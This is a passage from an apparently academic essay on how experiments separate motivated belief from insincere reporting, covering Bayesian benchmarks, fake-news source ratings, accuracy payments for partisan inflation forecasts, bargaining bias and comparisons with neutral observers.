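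But people may also distrust a source because of what they want to believe. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, considers a newspaper report that a politician has abused her office. Suppose a fair newspaper would print the accusation only if it were true, and a biased one would print it regardless. Before the article appears, a reader thinks the politician is as likely to be honest as corrupt, and the newspaper as likely to be fair as biased. The article rules out the combination of an honest politician and a fair newspaper, and leaves the other three equally likely. An unbiased reader should therefore conclude that the politician has a one in three chance of being honest. A reader determined to think her honest can keep his beliefs consistent only by deciding that the newspaper is biased, even if he has no feelings about the newspaper.

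Little's model has people choose the conclusion θ that maximizes

log f(θ | s) + v(θ),

where f(θ | s) is how likely the conclusion is given the evidence s, and v(θ) is how much the person would like to hold it. The conclusion covers everything the person is judging, here both the politician and the newspaper. So a researcher cannot rule out motivated reasoning by asking people how much they trust a source and checking that their conclusions follow from their answers, since the wish may already have affected the trust.

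### Supplying the evidence

Many political experiments compare how people judge information that favours their party with how they judge information that threatens it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, point out that the two kinds of information usually also differ in how well they fit what people already believe. In a study by Kahan, participants took a reasoning test and then learned either that people who accept climate change tend to score higher on it or that sceptics do. Participants on both sides thought the test more valid when their own side did better. But people on the left may already have expected climate sceptics to reason less well, because of what they had read or whom they knew. A test that contradicted this expectation would seem less credible to them even if they had no wish to flatter their side.

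Tappin and colleagues also warn against treating opinions about evidence as a measure of belief. In an earlier experiment by Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were especially critical of research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women, yet they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

In Tappin and colleagues' own design, 501 Americans first gave the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. After each answer they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two-thirds of the time, and later they judged all the statements again. The experimenter can calculate how an unbiased reasoner would update each person's first answer to each statement. Someone who starts at 30% should move to 46% after TRUE and to 18% after FALSE, whichever party the statement favours. A politically biased person would move too far after welcome signals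 or not far enough after unwelcome ones.

In this study and a second one, Tappin and colleagues found little evidence that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking were more politically biased. The higher scorers' final beliefs were closer to the Bayesian benchmark. This counts against the theory that clever partisans disagree most because they are better at defending their side, though a signal of just TRUE or FALSE gives them little to argue with. In the second study, the experimenters also measured how informative participants thought the signals were. This allows for differences in trust but, by Little's argument, might also treat some of the bias as a difference in trust.

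### Separating optimism from other errors

Experimenters can also supply the starting probability by asking about something nobody has private knowledge of, such as an urn of coloured balls. Even then, people may depart from Bayes' rule for reasons unrelated to what they wish were true. They often give too much or too little weight to all new evidence, or neglect what they knew before, and these habits can look like optimism.

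*Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026) estimates several such errors together. The experimenter selected one of 99 urns with different mixtures of red and blue balls, and participants judged what percentage of its balls were red. After each of two sequences of draws, they reported how likely they thought the various percentages were, not just a single best guess. The model summarizes these beliefs with two numbers, a and b, which work like running counts of red and blue balls. The expected share of red is a/(a + b). A Bayesian adds one to a for each red ball and one to b for each blue ball, while a biased participant adds α for each red and β for each blue. If she hopes for more red, α above 1 or β below 1 indicates optimism, and α greater than β means good news affects her more than bad.

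Suppose she starts with a and b both equal to 1, then sees six red balls and four blue. A Bayesian would expect 7/12 of the balls to be red, or 58%. If she counts each red ball as one and a half, she expects 10/15, or 67%, and appears optimistic. But she could also report 67% because the last few draws were all red and she reads too much into runs of either colour, an error known as the hot-hand fallacy. An analyst whose model leaves out runs could mistake this error for optimism. Reports of whole distributions help because they give the analyst both a and b, whereas a single percentage gives only their ratio. The model also has terms for runs, neglect of earlier evidence and a preference for evidence that confirms an existing belief.

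Gonzalez-Fernandez found that preference-based biases and general overreaction became less common once the model included these other errors, mostly because of the terms for runs. The hot-hand fallacy was the most common bias among individuals. Preferences still mattered for some participants, and pessimism produced some of the larger departures from Bayes' rule. Most biases cancelled out at the group level, so an average close to the Bayesian answer does not show that individuals reason well. Experiments on motivated reasoning that test only for optimism will probably overestimate it.

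### A message that should teach nothing

Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoids modeling these errors by giving people a message from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about its source. In one question, participants learn that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and estimate the rate in 2016. Their estimate is their median, the number they think the answer is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive either a message that the answer is greater than their estimate or a message that it is less. The message comes from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, and participants judge how likely it is to have come from True News.

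Let p be a participant's initial probability that the source is True News, and h her probability that the answer is above her guess. After the message "greater than", Bayes' rule gives

P(True News) = p·h / [p·h + (1 − p)(1 − h)].

If her guess really is her median, h is one half and the formula reduces to p, whether the answer is "greater than" or "less than". Her guess already reflects what she has heard about crime and how much she trusts the people she heard it from. A general tendency to overreact or underreact to evidence makes no difference, because there is no evidence to misweigh. If a Republican trusts the source more when the answer is "greater than" her guess, and a Democrat trusts it more when the answer is "less than" his, prior beliefs cannot explain the difference.

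Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed the attention checks, and 897 of those preferred one party to the other. Participants answered questions on nine political topics, on their own performance and on neutral matters such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Everyone received $3, and more accurate answers raised their chance of winning a $10 bonus. Guesses lost a point for each unit of error, which rewards people for giving the median of their beliefs. A quadratic rule rewarded honest ratings of the source.

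On political topics, participants rated messages that favoured their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages that did not. The difference was statistically clear on eight of the nine topics. Ratings of messages on neutral topics fell in between, so people seem both to overtrust welcome news and undertrust unwelcome news. Thaler estimates the gap at about 4 points for people who barely preferred one party and about 14 for the strongest partisans. Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political topics, since people whose guesses were wrong tended to believe messages that pushed them further in the same direction.

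Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with 1,050 people. The gap was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on new or altered ones. The effect is therefore real but modest, and its size depends on the questions.

### Whether the reports are sincere

When people's reports depart from Bayes' rule, their beliefs may not. Benoît and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have enjoyed betting on themselves or wanted to look good. In their second experiment, overstating one's chances by 30 percentage points cost less than 54 cents on average. In the published version, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) therefore claim only to rule out rational people "who care only about money". Gonzalez-Fernandez's α would also exceed 1 for someone who counted the balls correctly but liked reporting a high share of red. Little notes that the model of wishful conclusions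 can equally describe what people say they believe.

State-dependent utility cannot produce the gap in Thaler's design, as long as the value of money does not change between a participant's guess and her rating of the source. Suppose a dollar is worth more to her if the facts favour her party, as it was worth more to Beth if she did well. Her best guess then lies further toward her party's side than her true median, at the point where the two sides balance when each is weighted by how likely it is and how much money is worth to her there. She weighs the two sides in the same way when she rates the source, so they still balance and her best rating is p after either message.

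The design is more vulnerable to an inaccurate first guess. If p is one half, a Bayesian who privately believes there is a 54.5% chance that the truth lies on her party's side of her guess will show the full 9-point gap. This could happen if people guess hastily, then reconsider the question on the next page and think of more points in their party's favour. Thaler replies that participants spent about as long on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds). But people who reconsider would do so after either message, so equal times do not count against this explanation.

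Participants may also have used the ratings to support their party. Someone who believes 50% and reports 60% loses one point on average, which is worth about a cent at Thaler's conversion rate. If 45% of participants raised their ratings of welcome messages and lowered their ratings of unwelcome ones by one step of 10 percentage points, that would produce the whole 9-point gap. Anyone who had also exaggerated her first guess would need to shift her ratings further, because she would privately find the unwelcome message more credible.

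Thaler's best answer to this objection comes from the half of participants who guessed again after seeing the message. Someone who was only cheering would already have given her preferred number and have no reason to change it in one direction more than the other. Participants moved their guesses in line with welcome messages more often than with unwelcome ones. On a scale from −1, for moving against the message, to 1, for following it, the difference was 0.12. In the repeat experiment it was only 0.04, just short of conventional statistical significance. Participants also made the second guess on the same page as the rating, so someone who had just rated a welcome message as probably true may have changed her number to be consistent.

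## Comparing answers with experts and with people who have nothing at stake

Thaler designed the message himself, so he could say what an unbiased reader should conclude from it. Researchers can't work out the right conclusion this way for next year's inflation, a judge's award or a stranger's honesty, because people judge these from evidence that no experimenter has recorded. In these cases, researchers use other people's answers as the benchmark. They can put the same question to experts, or to bystanders who have the participants' evidence but nothing to gain from the answer. Some also ask experts to predict the experiment's results, but for a different purpose.

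### What a gap from the experts shows

If experts are usually close to the truth, the difference between their answers and the public's measures how far off the public is, but it does not explain the error. Researchers at the Cleveland Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, found that consumers' short-term inflation expectations moved further from the central bank's 2% goal in 2025, and further from one another. Professional forecasters' expectations showed no such change. The researchers linked the consumers' shift to their political affiliations, but the comparison with forecasters does not show that partisan motives caused it.

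But households also reason differently about the economy. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 10,000 American households and 100 academic experts about a historic surge in inflation. The households' explanations were simpler than the experts', focused more on supply than on demand, and were often politically charged. These explanations affected how households forecast inflation and interpreted news. Someone who thinks presidents control prices will expect high inflation under a president she considers incompetent, even if she wants inflation to be low.

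Experts have political leanings too. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) studies the economists who answer the Wall Street Journal's forecasting survey. It identifies the politics of 122 out of more than 300 forecasters from their donations, voter registration and work histories (Lakdawala, 2025). Under Republican presidents, Republican forecasters predicted economic growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters did. Under Democratic presidents, the two groups made similar predictions. The gap did not appear in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates.

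In Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025), Lakdawala says that Republican economists genuinely believe tax cuts do more for growth. In support, Kay and colleagues found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate. A forecaster merely cheering for the president would presumably also predict low unemployment. But growth is harder to forecast than unemployment, so an optimistic growth forecast is easier to excuse later. The Journal also publishes every forecaster's name, so forecasters have to consider their reputations and clients.

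Republican forecasters were also less accurate under Republican presidents. This suggests they were mistaken rather than better informed, but the period from 1986 to 2023 contains few presidencies. All four American recessions in those years began under Republicans, which would have made any optimistic forecaster less accurate.

Professional growth forecasts are therefore a slightly partisan benchmark. Professional inflation forecasts look safer, and the most detailed recent experiment on partisan answers is about inflation.

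### Paying partisans for inflation forecasts

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, asked how much of the partisan gap in inflation forecasts is cheap talk, meaning answers that people do not believe but give because they lose nothing by doing so. They surveyed Americans on the online platform Prolific in September 2024, under a Democratic president, and again in March 2025, under a Republican one. About half of the first thousand participants returned for the second survey, and new recruits brought the total to 2,017 responses.

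Participants first forecast inflation over the coming year. They then read the Federal Reserve's latest projection and forecast again, this time by spreading probabilities over a set of ranges. Everyone received $2 for taking part and a second payment a year later. The later payment was a flat $4 for one randomly chosen group and up to $10 for the others, depending on how close they came to actual inflation. Rholes and Wabitsch paid one of these other groups for the first forecast, another for the second, and a third for one of the two, chosen at random.

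The table gives the average first forecast, with the median in brackets. "Paid" means that the first forecast could earn an accuracy payment.

| | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, September 2024 | 2.1% (2.0%) | 0.2% (1.9%) |
| Republicans, September 2024 | 7.3% (3.0%) | 2.4% (2.0%) |
| Democrats, March 2025 | 14.9% (5.0%) | 6.3% (4.0%) |
| Republicans, March 2025 | −1.6% (1.8%) | −0.6% (2.0%) |

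Without payment for their forecasts, each party expected higher inflation when the other held the presidency. Rholes and Wabitsch measured the distance between the parties by, in effect, lining up each party's forecasts from lowest to highest and averaging the gaps between forecasts at the same rank. In September, the distance was 8.6 points under the flat fee and 2.2 points when the first forecast was paid for, a reduction of about 75%. In March, it was 18.2 points under the flat fee and 6.1 with payment for the first forecast, a reduction of about 66%.

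These figures leave out half of the respondents. People paid only for their second forecast had no financial reason to get the first right, while people paid for a randomly chosen forecast had a reason to get both right. When Rholes and Wabitsch include them, the reductions are 52% and 58%, and the September result falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Extreme answers also affect the results a great deal. In March, the gap between the median Democrat and the median Republican shrank only from 3.2 points to 2.

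Rholes and Wabitsch also state that forecasts paid for accuracy came closer to professional ones. They do not tabulate that comparison, but three of the four averages in the table moved toward the Federal Reserve's 2% goal. The exception is the Democrats' average in September, which fell from 2.1% to 0.2%. Forecasts paid for accuracy were also steadier. Among people who took part in both waves, Democrats on a flat fee revised their forecasts much more than everyone else, and accuracy payments removed about 90% of that difference.

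### What the payment removed

Rholes and Wabitsch infer that about two-thirds to three-quarters of the partisan gap is cheap talk, because that share disappears when participants are paid for accuracy. They think the rest is consistent with motivated belief. Both inferences are open to question.

Payment also makes people more careful. One respondent whose pay didn't depend on the answer predicted inflation of more than 3.5 million percent, a forecast too extreme for party loyalty to explain. Even after Rholes and Wabitsch trimmed the extremes, the standard deviation of first forecasts, a measure of their spread, was 19 points among people paid a flat fee and 9 points among those whose pay depended on their first forecast. Paid respondents also rounded their answers less. In March, 19% of them left the forecasting page, perhaps to look something up, compared with 8% of unpaid respondents.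 Payment still had a large effect after Rholes and Wabitsch allowed for these absences.

Carelessness can widen the measured gap even if politics has no effect on people's answers. Two random samples from the same population will differ somewhat, and they will differ more when answers are more scattered. Rholes and Wabitsch tested their result by shuffling the paid and unpaid labels among participants 100,000 times. That test would also detect an effect of payment that only made everyone's answers less scattered.

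Money might also weaken motivated reasoning itself, as Bénabou and Tirole's account implies. Rholes and Wabitsch accept this when they call politically motivated reasoning partly "incentive-elastic". If so, some of the bias that disappeared when participants were paid was distorted belief, and they cannot count all of it as cheap talk.

Rholes and Wabitsch have a better argument, based on timing. Payment had its largest effect on Republicans and Independents in September and on Democrats in March. They argue that if the parties simply had different information or fixed ideologies, the effect should not have shifted between groups when the presidency changed. This does count against carelessness as the whole explanation, since there is no obvious reason for Democrats to become careless in March. But the news that partisans follow also changes with the presidency. A Democrat answering quickly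 in March 2025 might think first of trade tensions and rising prices and say 10%. With $10 at stake, she might think for longer and say 4%. She would have corrected a hasty judgment, but she would have believed both answers when she gave them.

Rholes and Wabitsch's supporting evidence strengthens this alternative. Using the New York Fed's regular survey of consumers, they compared people in Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states. Among respondents who were optimistic about the economy, the gap between the two groups was 72% smaller for those who had completed at least five interviews than for those who had completed fewer. Among pessimists it did not shrink. Rholes and Wabitsch treat experience as a stand-in for payment because both make people more attentive. Yet experienced respondents earned nothing extra for accuracy, so they had no added financial reason to stop giving insincere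 answers that favored their party. If experience and payment work the same way, attention and learning may explain much of the effect of both.

### What the payment left

The gap that remained when people were paid could still include deliberate exaggeration like Clara's, since $10 a year from now is a modest incentive. Payment also wouldn't remove differences in what people have read.

Rholes and Wabitsch used the Federal Reserve's projection to test for motivated reasoning. If partisans differ only in the information they start with, they should respond similarly to a new figure from the same source. In the group paid a flat fee, Democrats closed about 95% of the distance between their first forecast and the projection, and Republicans closed about 88%. In the group where both forecasts could earn money, the figures were 91% and 90%. On average, participants in that second group showed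 no sign of partisan reasoning about the new evidence.

Rholes and Wabitsch found a difference when they grouped people by whether their party held the presidency. With payment, the president's supporters closed about 94% of the distance between their first forecast and the projection, while opponents closed about 87%. This difference came almost entirely from people who were not optimistic about the economy.

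That is weak evidence for motivated belief. People may reasonably trust official forecasts more when they trust the current government. Rholes and Wabitsch measured trust only in the second wave, after people had made their forecasts. They acknowledge that they found only that trust is associated with pessimism and party, and have not shown how the remaining gap arises. Their experiment is good evidence that flat-fee surveys exaggerate the gap between partisans' considered forecasts. It is still unclear how much of that exaggeration comes from people knowingly misreporting their beliefs.

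### Two sides of the same case

People with no stake in the answer would be a useful comparison group, but they are hard to find in politics. Even Independents may not qualify. In September 2024, Rholes and Wabitsch's unpaid Independents forecast 8.4% inflation, more than members of either party did. In a laboratory, experimenters can create the stake themselves and randomly assign who has it.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They assigned each student to be the plaintiff, suing for $100,000, or the defendant. The students guessed what a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and earned money or course credit if they came close. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and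 if they failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The outcome counted toward their course grades.

In the ordinary version, plaintiffs guessed about $21,800 more than defendants on average. Roles were assigned at random, so the two sides cannot have differed systematically in what they knew beforehand. The value of money doesn't easily explain the gap either. A high award makes the plaintiff richer, so she should if anything shade her guess downward, like the quiz-taker with a scholarship at stake.

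Students also acted on their guesses. Among pairs who failed to settle, the two guesses were $41,800 apart on average, compared with $6,600 among pairs who settled. Someone who privately expected a low award would have had good reason to settle rather than keep paying legal fees. Stubborn people might both claim more and bargain harder, but Babcock and colleagues also had a second, randomly chosen group list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. In that group, the gap fell to about $4,700 and 96% of pairs settled, compared with 65% without the instruction. Students could have inferred from the instruction which answer the researchers wanted, and this might have influenced their guesses, but it is less likely to have made them give up money in the bargaining.

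In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review this research and conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, which need not involve a wish to believe anything. A student preparing to argue for the plaintiff will look for the plaintiff's best points and remember them. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune.

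The experiment also lacked a group with no role in the dispute. Comparing plaintiffs with defendants shows that the role affected their guesses, but not whether plaintiffs guessed too high, defendants too low, or both. The judge's award does not settle this, because it is one person's opinion of the case.

### Adding people with no stake

The missing group became important in research on whether people think badly of others to excuse taking from them. In *Conveniently Upset* (2011), Di Tella and Perez-Truglia introduce the idea with a French proverb about a man who accuses his dog of rabies because he wants to kill it. They published the final version with two colleagues in 2015.

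The later version's main game pairs an allocator with a seller, each with 10 tokens. The allocator can take tokens from the seller or give some away. At the same time, the seller chooses whether the experimenter will buy everyone's tokens at 1.50 pesos each, or at 0.50 pesos each with an extra 5 pesos for the seller, which resembles taking a bribe. Some allocators could take up to eight tokens, and others only two. Sellers did not know which limit their allocator had, so it could not affect their honesty. Allocators then guessed what percentage of sellers had taken the bribe, and earned 5 pesos for a correct guess.

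Allocators who could take eight tokens guessed 64% on average, and those who could take two guessed 48%. The paper concludes that people who stood to gain more from taking had persuaded themselves that sellers were corrupt.

In *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (2019; journal version 2020), Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber point out that 66% of sellers actually took the bribe. Allocators with the most to excuse were therefore nearly right, while those with little to excuse thought too well of sellers. Di Tella's team instead compared both groups with allocators in an extra version of the experiment, who had no choice about how much to take and guessed 56%. By that standard, the first group was eight points too cynical and the second eight points too generous. But the extra version had only about 15 usable allocators, who were still dealing with a seller, and removing their choice also changed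 the seller's situation.

To get a better benchmark, Ging-Jehli and colleagues repeated the experiment in Zurich with 106 allocators and added 55 neutral observers. The observers read an allocator's instructions, answered the same comprehension questions and earned the same reward for a correct guess, but took no part in the game.

| | Average guess of the share taking the bribe |
|---|---|
| Allocators who could take two tokens | 33% |
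| Allocators who could take eight tokens | 47% |
| Neutral observers | 46% |
| Actual share | 42% |

The original difference between the two kinds of allocator appeared again. Ging-Jehli and colleagues accept this difference but dispute that it reflects cynicism. Compared with the observers, allocators who could take a lot were not biased, while those who could take little were too generous in their beliefs about others.

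Their explanation is a model in which a person, Ann, takes a share x of a sum and leaves the rest to Bob. Her satisfaction is

v(x) + d·v(1 − x),

where v is the value of a share to the person who gets it and d is how much she cares about Bob's share, which rises with how kind she believes him to be. Thinking well of Bob raises her satisfaction as long as he gets something, and it raises it more when he gets more. Ann therefore leans toward a good opinion of him, but less so when she can take most of the money. The costs of fooling herself and of losing the accuracy payment keep her belief near the truth. The model fits the Zurich results, though it also rules out cynical beliefs from the start, so it cannot explain them if they appear elsewhere.

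The observers also help test an explanation that involves no motive. A seller left with eight tokens earns 12 pesos honestly and 9 with the bribe, while a seller left with two earns 3 honestly and 6 with the bribe. An allocator who forgot that sellers did not know her limit might therefore expect honesty when she could take two tokens and corruption when she could take eight. In Zurich, observers were given an allocator's instructions partly so that they would also see one of the two limits. Their guesses did not differ significantly between the limits, which counts against this explanation, although a comparison with about 27 observers per limit could easily miss a moderate difference.

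In an earlier experiment, Ging-Jehli and colleagues used a game in which the first player could take chips from a second player, who could then use whatever he had left to take chips back, so taking everything was a form of self-defence. First players who took everything expected the second player, if left with all 10 chips, to take 8.2 from them, while those who took less expected 4.2. People who honestly expect to lose many chips have good reason to take everything first, so this gap doesn't show that their beliefs were excuses. Neutral observers expected 6.3 chips on average, all first players together expected 6.7, and second players actually chose to take 5.6. With 80 people in each role, these figures show no clear bias, but they don't rule out a bias of a chip or more.

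Comparisons with bystanders can show whether and how much a stake changed people's answers, but not whether it changed their beliefs. An allocator who has just taken eight tokens has a reason to say that sellers are corrupt, whatever she thinks. The Zurich researchers used random identity numbers and sealed envelopes so that they could not connect anyone with a decision. This should have reduced the wish to impress them, but someone could still type an answer that made her feel better. Allocators also lose money when sellers are corrupt, so a bonus might be worth slightly more to them in that case, but a few francs should make little difference.

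A newer design adds a direct test of whether a larger stake has a larger effect. Gao (2026), in *Motivated Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, registered an online experiment planned for July 2026 with 800 participants. Employers predict how willing another person is to work and decide how many tasks to assign that person. Workers make the same kind of prediction but assign nothing. Gao also varies how much employers gain from assigning tasks. If employers are excusing themselves, they should report higher predictions than workers do, especially when they gain more. Participants also report their own willingness to work, which will help identify people who assume that others are like themselves. The registration lists no results.

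### Predicting the experiment's result

Researchers sometimes ask experts to predict what an experiment will find. Musolff and Yanay (2025), in *Politically Motivated Reasoning*, collected such forecasts for a study of factual disagreements between American parties, with rewards for accuracy. The forecasters were predicting participants' answers, and nobody asked them for the correct answers to participants' questions. Their predictions therefore cannot show whether participants were biased. (Experts' predictions can also help to construct a bet that gets around state-dependent utility, which is a separate use.)

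Expert forecasts show how surprising a result is. Once people know an outcome, they tend to think they would have expected it, and a forecast recorded beforehand guards against that. If most experts predicted a large partisan gap and the experiment found none, readers have more reason to revise their views than if everyone had expected no gap. But an accurate forecast doesn't show that the forecaster's explanation is right. One expert may think partisans lie and another that they deceive themselves, yet both may predict a ten-point gap. Forecasts can help settle that disagreement only if researchers ask for them under conditions where the two explanations lead to different predictions.

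## Paying for accurate answers

The competing explanations predict different responses to a larger accuracy payment. Clara, the quiz-taker who knowingly exaggerates, reports r = m + n/(2b), where m is her belief, n is her taste for a high number and b is the stakes. With m = 50%, n = $2 and b = $10, she reports 60%. If the experimenter doubles b to $20, her best report falls to 55%. Ann and Beth still report 60%, Ann because she believes it and Beth because of the dinner she has promised.

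Under this model, two levels of stakes are enough to recover Clara's belief. Doubling the stakes removes half of her exaggeration, so subtracting the same amount again gives her belief of 50%. The same calculation gives 60% for both Ann and Beth, which matches Ann's belief but is ten points above Beth's. A report that does not change when the stakes rise may therefore come from a distorted belief, from state-dependent utility, or from evidence the experimenter did not account for.

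Beth's report can depend on how the experimenter raises the stakes. Suppose the binarized rule offers a $10 prize and the dinner she has promised costs $10. A $20 prize would cover the dinner and leave her $10, which is worth the same to her in either half. The whole prize is then worth 25 to her in the top half and 20 in the bottom half, so she reports 56% and looks just like Clara. A safer way to raise the stakes is to keep the prize at $10 and double the chance that this question counts for payment. Clara's exaggeration then costs her twice as much, while the prize is worth the same to Beth as before.

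The test also needs many participants. If reports have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experimenter needs about 250 people at each level of stakes to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop. If only a quarter of the participants are like Clara, the average drop is 1.25 points, and the experimenter needs about 4,000 people at each level.

### What else a payment changes

Clara's drop alone is not good evidence of misreporting. The payment raises the cost of a false answer, but as with the inflation forecasts, it may also make people think harder or reason less wishfully. In either case, the unpaid answer could have been sincere.

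People may also look up the answer. If an extra tenth of each party's respondents do so, the gap between the parties shrinks by about a tenth, as long as those people are no more partisan than the rest. Time limits make looking up answers harder, and questions about the future have no answer to look up.

A reward for the "correct" answer also encourages people to guess what the experimenter thinks is correct. A Republican who distrusts official statistics might give the official unemployment rate to earn a dollar but still believe another figure. The experimenter can ask for the rate that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published, but that measures whether the respondent knows the official figure, not whether she believes it.

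### Paying partisans, and paying them to admit ignorance

The best-known experiments come from Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2015. They begin with a model of a partisan choosing between two answers, one of which flatters her party. Let p be the probability she gives to the flattering answer, c the pleasure of cheering for her side, and I the payment for a correct answer. The model measures everything in units of the satisfaction she gets from giving an answer she is sure is true. The flattering answer is worth (1 + I)p + c to her, and the other is worth (1 + I)(1 − p). She therefore gives the flattering answer whenever

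c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

Suppose a Democrat for whom c is 0.6 thinks the flattering answer has a 30% chance of being right. Without payment, the right-hand side is 0.4, so she cheers. With a payment of 1, it is 0.8, so she gives the answer she believes. Any payment above 0.5 would be enough, but if she put the chance at 45%, the payment would have to exceed 5. If she thinks the two answers equally likely, no payment will change her answer, because switching doesn't improve her chance of winning. So a gap that survives payment need not reflect sincere disagreement, because people who know they don't know the answer lose little or nothing by giving the one that favors their party.

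Bullock and colleagues therefore also paid people for answering "don't know". In the model, this gives partisans who are unsure of the answer a certain reward if they forgo the answer that favors their party.

Their first experiment was part of a national internet survey in October 2008 and included 419 Democrats and Republicans. Respondents had 20 seconds for each question, on subjects such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush. For half of them, each correct answer earned an entry, worth about 17 cents, in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The second experiment, in 2012, recruited 795 partisans on Mechanical Turk. One group received a flat bonus of 50 cents, and another received between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. A third group could also choose "don't know" and receive between a fifth and a third of the payment for a correct answer.

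| | Gap between the parties, as a share of the scale | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, no payment for accuracy | 11.8% | |
| 2008, draw entry for each correct answer | 5.3% | 55% |
| 2012, flat bonus | 14.5% | |
| 2012, payment for correct answers | 5.8% | 60% |
| 2012, payment for correct answers and for "don't know" | 2.8% | about 80% |

These figures cover only questions on which unpaid partisans had disagreed. To catch people looking things up, the 2008 survey also included questions about obscure facts, such as the year Bangladesh became independent. Paid respondents did no better than unpaid ones on those questions.

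When "don't know" paid, people chose it for 48% of their answers. To give any other answer, they placed a slider that covered a fifth of the scale, so even a blind guess could have about a 20% chance of being right. Yet when "don't know" paid only a fifth as much as a correct answer, 46% of answers were still "don't know". Some people may have preferred a few certain cents to a gamble, but this is strong evidence that many respondents knew they had little idea of the answer.

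Part of the 80% reduction comes from how Bullock and colleagues scored "don't know" answers, which they placed at the same point on the scale for both parties. Replacing 48% of the answers with a shared value would by itself reduce a gap of 5.8 points to about 3. The option identified people without an opinion, but those who still gave a number seem to have disagreed about as much as people who had no "don't know" option.

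Larger payments generally reduced the gap more, from 56% at 10 cents to 80% at $1. But 75 cents reduced it less than 10 cents did, and the evidence that the smallest and largest payments had different effects was weak. The experiment was too small to properly test whether the size of the payment matters.

### Less partisan and less accurate

In *You Cannot be Serious* (2013; journal version 2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna asked national samples factual questions about the economy. Of the 618 people who completed the 2004 survey, a random group earned $1 for each correct answer. Of the 1,511 who completed the 2008 survey, a third could earn $2 for each correct answer, and another third received only a message saying that accurate answers were important for the research.

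Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, report the published finding that unpaid respondents made mistakes that favoured their own party 12 percentage points more often than mistakes that favoured the other. Payment cut this gap to 6 points. The message in 2008 worked about as well as $2. This is hard to explain if payment works by making people lose money for false answers, since the message attached no such loss to them. It may have appealed to people's honesty or made them more careful.

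Looking up answers probably doesn't explain the result. Some respondents took the survey through a television set without a usable browser, and others had slow dial-up connections. Payment had much the same effect on them as on people with fast connections.

The 2008 survey also named President Bush in the questions for a random half of respondents. Without his name, Democrats were 16 points more likely than Republicans to overstate economic problems, and payment or the message reduced this gap to 5 points. With his name, the gap was 22 points and fell only to 16. (The analysis left out the 40% of Republicans who disapproved of Bush's handling of the economy, so it compares his supporters and opponents more than the two parties.) An experimenter who wants to measure factual beliefs should therefore leave politicians' names out of the questions where possible.

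The most revealing result is that Republicans who knew a fair amount about politics gave gloomier answers about the economy when they had a reason to be accurate. These answers were less partisan but also less accurate. Most people thought the economy was worse than it was, so answers favorable to Bush were often closer to the truth. If these Republicans had been hiding the correct answer, they would have become more accurate. They seem instead to have relied on a simple rule, such as "our president is doing well", and dropped it when they thought harder. Knowledgeable Democrats did become more accurate. Prior and colleagues conclude that some partisans are knowingly wrong and others are lazy.

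### Congenial inference

Political scientists call a low-effort form of motivated reasoning congenial inference. A respondent has no ready answer, so she works one out on the spot, and considerations that favour her party come to mind first. For example, a Democrat might hastily forecast 10% inflation under a Republican president, then think again and say 4% when money is at stake. Another Democrat may have expected 4% all along, said 10% to criticize the president, and told the truth for the money, so the experimenter would see the same two answers from both.

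This is why a payment effect alone doesn't show that anyone was lying. Congenial inference is a form of motivated reasoning, but it takes place during the survey and may leave no lasting belief. Bullock and Lenz also describe a kind of inference with no partisan motive. Someone who doesn't know what happened to inflation under Ronald Reagan, but knows he was a Republican, may honestly base her best guess on her opinion of Republicans. Payment could make her question that guess too.

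Other features of an experiment can help separate the explanations.

| What the experimenter does | If people knowingly misreport | If people make congenial inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for correct answers | The gap shrinks | The gap shrinks |
| Mentions the payment only after people have read the question | The gap still shrinks | The gap shrinks less, if people have already settled on an answer |
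| Checks whether paid answers are more accurate | They should be, if people knew the truth | They may be less partisan without being more accurate |
| Lets people choose a source of information before answering | Payment need not change their choice | Payment should make their choice less partisan |

Khanna and Sood tried mentioning the payment late. This works only once, because people then expect payment on every later question. The evidence on whether payment improves accuracy is mixed. In Prior and colleagues' data, it did in 2004 but not in 2008.

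Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, paid for correct answers and let respondents look for information before each question. According to a summary from the Shorenstein Center, a Harvard research centre on media and politics, partisan cheering widened the factual divide only modestly, and payment had no effect on the partisan divide in where people looked. If payment had made respondents reason more even-handedly, they might have consulted less partisan sources. They didn't, so the modest change in their answers looks more like some of them ceasing to misreport. But a conservative who sincerely considers a conservative outlet the most accurate has even more reason to consult it when accuracy pays. Payment could also make people search their own memories more fairly without changing which outlet they pick.

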